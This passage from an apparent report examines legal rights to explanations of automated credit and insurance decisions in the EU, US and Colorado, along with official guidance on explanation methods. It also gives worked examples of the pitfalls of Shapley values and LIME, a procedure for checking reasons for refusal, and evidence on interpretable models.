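The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the CJEU widened it in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, so that a score can count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). The EU's new consumer credit directive goes further and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment,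 including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review. Górski points out that "logic" could still mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness. The start date of this right is less clear. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess creditworthiness. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

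Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests the original date still applies to it. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. Even then, as The Legal 500 notes, a high-risk system in use before that date generally falls under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

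For consumer loans, this uncertainty may matter little. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that the consumer credit directive provides it. If so, the article would matter more for other high-risk decisions, such as hiring.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain those reasons. They can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet their internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help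 the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, published two circulars on how this applies to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it stated that a lender can't justify failing to give reasons by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. It added that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders using them must be able to check their accuracy. In the second, from 2023, it stated that lenders must not choose a reason from the regulator's sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason for the decision. For example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if a lender had cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped.

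The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, including the warning about post-hoc methods, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender that can't tell which factors led to a refusal therefore still has a legal problem.

A Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when software materially influences an unfavourable decision about lending, employment, housing, insurance or other important services. Within 30 days, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out what kinds of personal data it used and where they came from, how to correct errors, and how to request a human review. The company must offer that review only where it is commercially reasonable.

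The bill does not expressly require the company to tell the person which factors counted most, but the human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the software's output. An attribution might therefore be more useful to the reviewer than to the applicant. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify what the notices should contain. A lender that already sends a federal notice need not send a second one if the first also meets Colorado's requirements.

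The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general enforces the law, which gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

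### From Shapley values to reasons

A lender with a boosted-tree model can turn Shapley values into reasons for refusal as follows.

1. Choose a comparison group and calculate the applicant's Shapley values relative to it.
2. Keep the features that pushed her score towards refusal.
3. Combine features that describe the same thing, such as the balances on several credit cards.
4. Rank the results and keep the largest few, usually no more than four.
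5. Translate each into plain words, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

The first step can determine which reason the toy lender's refused applicant receives. The table compares her, with her score of 6, to the average applicant and to two people who only just reached the cut-off of 8.

| Comparison | Income | Savings | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 1, savings 1) | +2 | +3 | None |
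| Approved applicant (income 4, savings 2) | −5 | +3 | Income |
| Approved applicant (income 2, savings 4) | 0 | −2 | Savings |

In the first row, both features count in her favour, because she earns more and has saved more than the average applicant, so this comparison gives the lender no reason for refusing her. Comparing her with people who passed does give a reason, but it depends on which people are chosen, even though her data, the formula and the cut-off stay the same. If everyone who just passes is like one of the two approved applicants in the table, her main reason is income when more than a fifth of them are like the first, and savings otherwise.

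Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those at or slightly above the passing score. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. These rules suit scorecards that add up points, where marginal Shapley values give exactly the same differences from the average. A formula that multiplies its inputs has no separate points for each factor, so the commentary's two methods have no single obvious equivalent, although Shapley values can still divide the total among the factors.

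A lender can state what would have changed its decision without choosing a comparison group. For this applicant, an income of 2.67 or savings of 4 would have been enough, whoever else applied. The lender still has to choose which of these changes to mention, and she wouldn't learn from either one what set her apart from the people it approved.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They then weighted the ratings according to their reading of what each part of the act requires.

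For Article 86, SHAP scored highest with 0.80 out of 1, and Anchors, which produces if-then rules, scored 0.68. SHAP's score is the average of its ratings for faithfulness (1.0), robustness (0.8) and brevity (0.6). Under the same formula, LIME scored 0.40. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals of the kind the CJEU had in mind, scored 0.67 because its rating for stability was the lowest.

The result depends on judgements about each method. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them using the research literature. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they don't report a similar test of the ratings. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, its total would be 0.67 and Anchors would come first.

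SHAP's ratings may be too high. Its top rating for faithfulness implies that it credits only features that influenced the output, but conditional Shapley values can credit features the model never uses. Its stability rating of 4 assumes a fixed model, but Caraker and colleagues found that retraining can change the main reason given for refusing an applicant. Sovrano and colleagues call the scores a guide to promising methods, not proof of compliance.

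### Evidence for challenging a decision

An explanation might score well on all these properties and still not help a person contest a refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right and wants to know how to get a better one, whereas someone contesting it believes it was wrong and needs evidence to show that.

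They give the example of a LIME explanation in which asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. An applicant would reasonably suspect a mistake. They prove that if her intuition is correct and LIME's surrogate fits well enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near her case. But the model could still be right about her, and most models are wrong somewhere. They prove similar limits for counterfactuals and Anchors. They don't prove a result for Shapley values, but they argue in a footnote that one variant can't reliably reveal even a nearby error, because it relies on predictions for people very different from the applicant.

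Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence instead. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. If the toy lender recorded her savings as 3 when they were 4, correcting the figure raises her score to 8, and the lender should approve her. She needs to see the values the lender used and be able to run the model on corrected ones. An attribution of "savings: +3 points" alone would not reveal the error.

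Disagreement among equally good models is another good reason to look at a refused application again. Suppose a lender trains ten models that perform equally well, and six refuse an applicant while four approve her. Whichever decision her data justify, at least four of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random would have at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. This doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake, since the six models may be right.

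An applicant can also offer relevant facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. The lender's model can't process this evidence, so a person has to judge it. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that all this could be expensive and that letting applicants query a model might expose company secrets. They reply that without such evidence the right to contest a decision may be meaningless, and that a lender that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

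They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to this evidence. The case is clearest for the applicant's own data, since the CJEU confirmed that she can obtain and check it. The court's remark about the effect of changing her data gives some support for a right to query the model. Its judgment does not mention disagreement between models, so that part of the argument is more speculative.

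### Justification instead of explanation

Górski instead objects that customers can't use technical explanations. If a bank told a customer that her age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, she still wouldn't know why age is relevant to the loan or whether the bank may lawfully consider it. Górski also cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations, because they were used to facts and arguments rather than highlighted passages.

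Górski thinks the bank should justify its refusal by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Judges are expected to give reasons that others can examine, not to describe their brain activity. A Polish court that consults an expert can't justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank using an outside credit score should meet a similar standard.

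A sensible justification may not be the real reason for a decision. Suppose the toy lender told the applicant that she had not been in her job long enough. That could be a sensible ground for refusing a loan, but the formula doesn't use it, so the justification would fail the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" and Regulation B's requirement that reasons relate to factors the lender actually considered. Górski proposes a broad right that includes technical explanation as well as legal justification. Marginal Shapley values could help the bank's staff check that each factor in a draft justification affected the score, even if the customer never saw the numbers.

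### The lender's interest in the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that local post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the transparency that the law seeks. The party giving the explanation has an interest in the outcome, and it also chooses the model, the explanation method and the settings. A lender explaining a refusal, for example, may face a complaint or a lawsuit over what it says, whereas a developer debugging her own model has no reason to mislead herself. Because reasonable methods disagree and nobody has established which one is correct, the applicant can't show that the lender chose badly.

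Every row in the toy lender's table is correctly calculated, so a lender could give either "income" or "savings" as the main reason without stating anything false. The applicant would have no way to find out that another comparison gave a different answer. Explanations can also be deliberately designed to make a harmful model look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner with enough access to check an explanation could test the model directly instead. This is a strong argument for audits, but it doesn't help an applicant deciding whether to complain. Many lenders also have good reasons to explain their decisions honestly, such as keeping customers who will qualify later.

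The evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend has some of the same weaknesses, because the lender would supply it. They propose that lenders draw the set of equally good models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, which would make it harder to select favourable ones. The applicant can most easily check the data about herself, by comparing the recorded income with her payslip. To check the rest, she needs someone independent who can see the model. In CK's case, the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her didn't match the assessment that had lost her the contract, and she needed an authority and several courts to establish what the company owed her.

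## Official guidance on methods, and why it is thin

The laws on refused credit let lenders decide how to work out the reasons they give, so lenders must look to supervisors and standards bodies for advice on methods. Documents from these bodies describe many of the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP but offer little help with the settings that determine the numbers these methods produce, such as the baseline, the value function and the kernel width.

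### What the documents cover

The fullest free advice on methods comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its national institute for data science, The Alan Turing Institute. Their *Explaining AI in practice* is part of a set of guidance from May 2020 (Hackston, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’ guidance*, 2021). An annex, ICO's *Supplementary models*, describes eleven groups of methods with their uses and limitations.

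The annex warns that it "remains unclear" how to define the neighbourhood in LIME, and that small changes in its scale can lead to very different explanations. In the toy lender example, the coefficients on income and savings fall from 3 and 2 to 1 and 1 as the kernel widens. But the annex doesn't tell developers how to choose a width. It also treats sampling features as if they were independent, known as marginal sampling, as a drawback of SHAP. It omits the opposing view that marginal sampling is right for explaining a model because it gives no credit to features the model ignores.

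The ICO's checklist *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* also advises developers who use social or demographic data to prefer interpretable models. Those who still need a black box should combine several kinds of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals, and put fidelity to the model first. They should also ask whether LIME or SHAP is "reliable enough in the context of our particular AI system", but the ICO gives no test for deciding this.

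*Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, is not a statutory code, and it carries a notice that it is under review because of a 2025 data law. The ICO has since consulted on new draft guidance about automated decisions, from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*, 2026). That draft focuses on the legal provisions (ICO, 2026), so it may not update the advice on methods.

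For financial supervisors, the main overview is the September 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. It gives their own views, not official policy. They list five limitations of explanation techniques:

- An explanation may not match the model's actual decision.
- Small changes to the input can produce a very different explanation.
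- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

They still suggest that supervisors could require such techniques for black-box models in critical activities, preferably several at once, and they consider counterfactuals more suitable for lay people. But their short description of LIME is wrong. LIME gives higher weights to altered copies that resemble the original case, and a factor the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. They describe LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors when changing them barely affects the output, which, taken literally, would give the most weight to an ignored factor.

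Insurance supervisors coordinate their work through the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests that insurers could use complex models provided they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME. Its advice on which tool suits which task is inconsistent. The text proposes SHAP for explaining claims decisions and LIME for underwriting, while a table on the same page proposes decision trees for claims and SHAP for underwriting. IAIS gives no reason for either set of pairings.

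American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It names no explanation method. The closest it comes is a remark that when a model's theory is hard to evaluate, other assessments may be more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, such as the boosted trees that many lenders use. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

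The change also removed some earlier advice on explanations. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the office's handbook on the subject. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC had asked banks in that handbook to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use.

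The table compares the four main documents.

| Document | Names methods? | Says when to use which? | Sets parameters or a baseline? | Requires a test of faithfulness or stability? | Requires a test with users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO and The Alan Turing Institute | Yes, eleven groups | Partly, through strengths and weaknesses | No | No, but recommends fidelity as a goal | No, but asks for understandable accounts |
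| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Yes, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals | Partly, by audience | No | No, but lists limitations | No |
| IAIS | Yes, including SHAP and LIME | Only by example | No | No, but asks insurers to document limitations | No, but asks for plain language |
| Federal Reserve | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these documents recommend tests of the model but not of its explanations. For example, IAIS suggests checking how much an insurer's model responds to small changes in its inputs. A model can pass that check even if LIME explains the same prediction differently on each run.

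International standards bodies have gone into more technical detail. In September 2025, ISO/IEC published the first edition of a technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, priced at 204 Swiss francs. It has about nine pages on post-hoc methods, two on evaluating the explanation component of a system, and an annex on concerns and limitations. It is meant to help organisations select methods and comply with regulation.

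The ISO/IEC definitions may allow explanations that the law would not. The March 2025 draft defined an explanation as an understandable expression of either a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. Under that definition, a lender could cite a sensible ground that its formula never uses, such as too little time in a job. European and American law would both require the factors that the lender used.

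Other official documents are more general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. One is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, but NIST did not set a test for this. The medical-device regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint transparency principles in 2024. These cover who needs information about a device, what they need to know and when they should receive it, but don't recommend an attribution method.

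### A premium explained in percentages

The most concrete advice in these documents is an example of what an insurer might tell a customer. To illustrate SHAP, IAIS suggests telling her that the main influences on her premium were her "driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30% impact) and location (20% impact)". Other factors presumably account for the remaining 10%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat the example.

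Shapley values are not percentages, and IAIS doesn't explain the conversion. The obvious way is to ignore the signs and divide each value by the total. Suppose the average premium is £500 and three customers have these Shapley values:

| Customer | Driving history | Vehicle | Location | Other factors | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +£40 | +£30 | +£20 | +£10 | £600 |
| B | −£40 | −£30 | −£20 | −£10 | £400 |
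| C | +£40 | −£30 | −£20 | +£10 | £500 |

All three would receive the same sentence. Customer A pays more than average because of her driving history, and customer B pays less because of his, but neither could tell this from the percentages. Customer A might also take "40% impact" to mean that her driving history accounts for £240 of her £600 premium, but the Shapley value is £40.

The sentence also leaves out the comparison group and the value function, so an insurer could follow the IAIS example exactly and still choose among very different answers. For the toy lender's applicant, with an income of 2 and savings of 3, the same conversion gives income 40% and savings 60% if the baseline is the average applicant, but 50% each if the baseline is zero. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.8, marginal Shapley values give income 38% and savings 62%, while conditional values give 0% and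 100%.

The customer sees only the percentages, although IAIS warns in a footnote to the table that these tools have technical limitations that insurers should consider and document.

### Possible reasons for the gap

One likely reason the guidance is thin is that explanations have no agreed ground truth. A supervisor can't order firms to use the most accurate method if researchers don't agree on how to measure accuracy, and well-known tests can mislead, as when blurring a saliency map improves its score. This can explain why none of the four documents declares one method correct, but not why they don't ask for the settings. A supervisor doesn't need a ground truth to ask an insurer which baseline it used, or whether the explanation changes with a different random seed.

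The guidance is also thin because it doesn't specify what question an explanation should answer. IAIS wants explanations that help insurers justify premiums to customers and regulators. A customer may want to know why she pays more than her neighbour, while a regulator may want to know whether the model prices risk correctly across all customers. These questions need different baselines, and the second needs a global explanation. IAIS recognises that the two audiences need different amounts of detail, but it doesn't discuss how this affects the choice of method.

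Even the terms are not settled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it, and they note that NIST uses the two words the other way round. A bank that reads both could give the wrong kind of explanation and think it has met a request.

Official texts can be specific when their purpose is narrow. The commentary to Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, deals only with the main reasons for refusing an applicant. It suggests two groups to compare the applicant with, which comes close to setting a baseline. None of the four documents in the table sets one. The commentary can also be specific because it works best for a simple kind of model, scorecards that add up points.

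Another obstacle for complex models is that results on one task often don't carry over to another. Marginal Shapley values did better than conditional ones in a test on loans, but worse in a test on leukaemia genes. The ranking of saliency methods can depend on how the tester deletes pixels. The ICO's guidance covers every industry, so it has good reason to advise judging methods case by case. A banking or insurance supervisor has less reason to do so, because it could test a few methods on the kinds of data and models that its firms use most.

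Regulators may also leave out detail to keep their rules neutral about technology. In its *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper* (2025), IAIS gives technology neutrality as one of its aims. The International Actuarial Association had asked for examples of how organisations use techniques such as LIME and SHAP. IAIS replied that its section on explanations was deliberately high-level, to accommodate different tools, and that later work might include more examples.

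Neutrality is a reason not to make SHAP compulsory, but it doesn't rule out every specific requirement. For example, a regulator could require an insurer to tell a customer whom it compared her with, whatever explanation method it used. IAIS also names SHAP and LIME despite its neutrality. Naming a method without specifying its settings may be the worst compromise, because firms can treat the mention as an endorsement and accept the software's defaults.

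Supervisors also have few studies of deployed systems. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, interviews and short experiments, which don't show whether explanations reduce wrong refusals or help customers correct errors over several years. A supervisor who required a test with users would therefore have little basis for setting a pass mark. But the thin guidance partly causes this shortage of evidence. Supervisors could ask firms to run such tests and report the results, even before they know what counts as a good result.

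Industry pressure was another influence in the IAIS consultation. The Institute of International Finance, which represents financial firms, complained that the draft's section on testing models was too prescriptive and counted nine uses of "should" in two paragraphs. IAIS replaced some of them with phrases such as "may wish to". The European Financial Congress, a Polish organisation, instead objected that LIME and SHAP were inadequate for complex models and asked for more robust standards. IAIS, which also wanted to keep the document concise, answered that it mentioned the tools without requiring them, and made no change. It accepted a request for softer wording but not two requests for more on explanation methods, though one consultation can't show how much industry influenced other regulators.

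A shortage of expertise may also contribute. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect authorities will have to train staff to understand the explanations that firms submit. They say this will not be trivial, and their own mistake about LIME suggests they are right.

### The case for staying general

Official guidance can last much longer than the techniques it describes, which gives regulators a strong argument against prescribing methods. American supervisors issued SR 11-7 in 2011, before gradient saliency for image classifiers, LIME or SHAP existed, and it stayed in force for 15 years. If they had prescribed the best technique of the time, banks might have had to keep using it long after better ones appeared. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations makes the same argument in *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025), though insurers also have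 an interest in lighter rules.

General guidance also lets supervisors ask for more when the stakes are higher. The Federal Reserve points out that similar models can present different risks at different banks. An error in a model that sorts invoices is usually easy to correct, whereas an error in a lending model can deprive someone of a home. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms set explainability standards for each use and that supervisors expect more for riskier uses. This leaves firms to decide what counts as a good enough explanation, which is the hardest part.

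They would even allow some complex models that fall slightly short of those explainability standards, if the models perform clearly better. In return, a bank might have to test more often whether the model's outputs stay consistent, keep people involved in decisions, and install automatic cut-offs that stop the model in extreme conditions. These safeguards protect the bank and its customers as a group by limiting the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, but they don't tell a refused applicant why the model refused her.

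The argument that rules will become obsolete is convincing for rules that name a method, but much less so for rules about disclosure. A requirement to state the comparison group would have made as much sense for a scorecard in 2011 as it does for a boosted-tree model now. General rules also depend on firms making good technical choices, but practitioners often choose methods because they are popular or easy to use.

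Some authorities may become more specific. The OCC and the other American agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The law firm Hogan Lovells sees European regulators moving towards more detailed expectations about explanations, and cites draft guidance on the right to an explanation that the Dutch data protection authority published on 21 April 2026.

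## Choosing, checking and reporting an attribution

Official guidance leaves most technical settings to the firm, but a firm can put together a reasonable procedure from the research. Some steps are better supported by evidence than others.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question and who is asking it | Judgement, though theorems rule out attributions as answers to some questions |
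| 2. Choose the comparison group | Judgement; arithmetic shows only that the choice matters |
| 3. Choose the version that answers the question | Theorem (marginal values give zero to features the model ignores) and experiments |
| 4. Group correlated features | Experiments on retrained models, plus judgement about the groups |
| 5. Repeat over samples and retrained models | Theorem and experiments |
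| 6. Change the inputs and run the model again | Theorem |
| 7. Test with users against a no-explanation control | Experiments |
| 8. Record the choices | Judgement |

The evidence supports each of these eight steps individually, but it doesn't show that a lender who follows all of them gives better reasons than one who follows none.

### Setting up the calculation

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a boosted-tree model and approves everyone with at least 600 points. One applicant scores 560, and the lender must give her the main reasons for its refusal. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

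The applicant wants to know which of her details put her score below the scores of people the lender approved, so she needs to know what the model used. A developer deciding which columns to keep needs to know which ones improve the predictions, and the answer can be different. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees to predict a random number from 20 features unrelated to it. SHAP values showed that the model relied on these features. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column of unseen data and measures how much worse the predictions become, rated them all as irrelevant. Both results were right, because the model used the features but they did not improve its predictions on unseen data.

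The lender compares her with applicants who scored between 600 and 620, whose average is 608. The commentary to Regulation B allows such a group. A worked example by Sarpong and Commey instead compares each borrower with 1,000 cases from the training data. This comparison suits questions about predicted risk, but it may give a refused applicant no reason, as happened with the toy lender.

The lender uses marginal values because it must not cite a column that the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal values by default for tabular data, and discussing conditional values if some columns are closely related by construction.

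Three of the lender's columns describe card debt: the balances on two cards and the share of the limit used. Their values are −9, −8 and −7, so missed payments would rank first if each column were ranked separately. Added together, the three columns total −24, which ranks card debt first.

| Reason | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Card debt (three columns) | −24 |
| Missed payments | −15 |
| Income | −12 |
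| Time in job | −3 |
| Savings | +6 |
| Total | −48 |

The easiest way to group columns is to add their Shapley values, but treating the group as a single player can give a different answer. Suppose two card-debt columns and income add 6 points, but only when all three are known. Each column gets 2 points, so adding gives card debt 4 and income 2. If card debt is treated as one player, card debt and income get 3 each. The lender should pick one approach in advance and use it for everyone.

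A correlation table won't find every group of related features. If savings are high among the youngest and oldest applicants and low in between, age and savings could have a correlation near zero even though they are clearly related. Molnar and colleagues advise adding at least one measure that detects such curved relationships. They also point out that a group is only useful if people can name it. An applicant can understand "card debt", but not a set of columns that happen to be related.

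### Repeating the calculation and running the model again

TreeSHAP computes exact values for a given comparison group, but the lender drew its 1,000 comparison cases at random, so the values depend partly on the draw. In this example, a new draw moves each value by about a point, too little to change their order. The lender then trains 25 more models on resampled data, and card debt ranks first in 23 of them. If card debt and missed payments had swapped places in half the models, the lender could have named both without ranking them.

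According to Molnar and colleagues, describing one model requires only fresh samples, but drawing conclusions about the data also requires refitting the model. The applicant needs only fresh samples, but retraining can still help her, because a person should review the refusal if many of the 25 models would approve her.

The lender tests the reasons by changing the applicant's data. It replaces the values in all three card columns with values from the approved applicants, changing the columns together so that the balances still match the share of the limit used. Her average score rises from 560 to 585. Replacing only her missed payments raises it to 574, and replacing both raises it to 603. Both reasons pass the test because each change improves her score. But neither change alone would get her approved, so the lender must not suggest in its letter that paying off the cards would have been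 enough.

The test has to keep every other feature at the applicant's own value. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, one feature raised the outcome by 6 per unit in half the cases and lowered it by 6 per unit in the other half. A plot of the feature's average effect was almost flat, while separate curves for each case showed the effect clearly.

Another method might rank her reasons differently. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and value functions, then measuring the sampling error of each. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. For the toy lender, differences in baselines or value functions would explain most of the conflicts between methods.

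### When to withhold the explanation

A second applicant scores 590. To keep the arithmetic short, treat everything about him except his income as a single feature.

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 608 |
| Income only | 575 |
| Everything except income | 585 |
| Everything | 590 |

Income lowers the applicant's score by 33 points if it is added first and raises it by 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −14. The rest of his file gets −4. The software would therefore list income as the main reason for refusal. But when the lender replaces only his income with those of approved applicants, his score falls from 590 to an average of 585, so his actual income helped him slightly, given the rest of his file.

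More computation won't fix this, because −14 is the exact value. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, a correct attribution can point the wrong way, as it does here. If a letter gave his low income as the reason, he could spend a year earning more and then get a lower score.

The lender should withhold this explanation, but Regulation B still requires it to give reasons. In practice, it must therefore withhold the automated decision too, and have a member of staff decide the application and record the reasons. Developers should also find out why the score falls as income rises. If they find no good reason, they can retrain the model with the constraint that more income never lowers the score. Rudin counts such constraints as a mild form of interpretability.

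The lender should use its judgement to decide how large a mismatch counts as a failure, and do so before it sees the results. An audit of many features is also likely to produce false alarms. Molnar and colleagues calculate that if an analyst tests 50 features that have no effect, each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks important is about 92%.

### Testing with users and recording the choices

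The reasons can pass every check and still not help the people who receive them. Moshkovitz and colleagues advise measuring whether explanations improve performance on a task, rather than whether users find them plausible or satisfying. The lender could plant an error in the file of an imaginary refused applicant, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, and give the file to volunteers. Half of them would also see the reasons for the refusal. If that half found the error no more often than the other half, the reasons would be failing at one of their main purposes.

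For the record itself, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist. The right-hand column fills it in for the first applicant.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees; score in points for one applicant |
| Features and display | Card columns added together; signs shown |
| Baseline | 1,000 applicants who scored 600 to 620 |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Sampling or path | TreeSHAP, all subsets |
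| Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity |
| Approximation and uncertainty | About 1 point between draws of the comparison group |
| Sanity check | Values change completely for a model trained on shuffled outcomes |
| Faithfulness and stability | Score rises when either main reason changes; similar applicants get similar values |
| Known weaknesses | Income and card debt are correlated, so some test inputs are unrealistic |

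The list takes little time to fill in and would let another analyst reproduce the numbers. Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It has no entry for who will read the explanation, and its suggested stability measures cover small changes to the input but not retraining. A lender should add both, along with the result of any user test.

Moshkovitz and colleagues give a shorter checklist for research papers: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. A firm could use this checklist to decide whether a new method is worth trying.

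### Interpretable models

The lender could avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read directly. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions based on tables of meaningful features, such models are usually about as accurate as black boxes. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues won a prize with an interpretable additive model instead, and she reports that black boxes predicted no better on those data.

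Her explanation is that many models usually fit a finite data set almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. An accurate simple model is therefore likely to exist, but not guaranteed for any particular lender. Finding one can also take much more computing and expertise than training a black box.

Recent comparisons suggest that how much accuracy a lender loses depends heavily on which interpretable model it chooses. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models on seven data sets by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The table shows how far each interpretable model fell short of XGBoost's boosted trees.

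| Interpretable model | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| XNNTab, a neural network designed to be readable | −0.002 | 0.064 |
| Decision tree | 0.015 | 0.190 |
| Logistic regression | 0.015 | 0.616 |

XNNTab's developers ran this comparison and left out a leading candidate, the explainable boosting machine. This is a generalised additive model that learns its curves by boosting, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues also tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, and explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes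 such as default, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a data set did not predict which would do best. They tested no black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, did include black boxes, and found that boosted trees, deep networks and combinations of several models performed best on 51 carefully chosen data sets. But their main ranking counts how often one model beats another, so a model can rank first by winning often, even if its margins are small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two smaller studies. One found that using interpretable models led to a limited loss of accuracy in 16 drug-research tasks. The other found no direct trade-off with accuracy in public policy problems, but also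 no evidence that the interpretable models were easier to explain.

A lender therefore has to fit both kinds of model to its own data. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a simple model and adding complexity only if the gain in accuracy is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

An interpretable model leaves some choices open. An additive model with one interaction term reproduces the toy lender's scores exactly, so nobody has to estimate the contributions or check whether they are faithful. But the lender must still decide how to describe the 2 points the applicant gets only because her income and savings are both high, and choose a comparison group before it can give a reason for refusing her.

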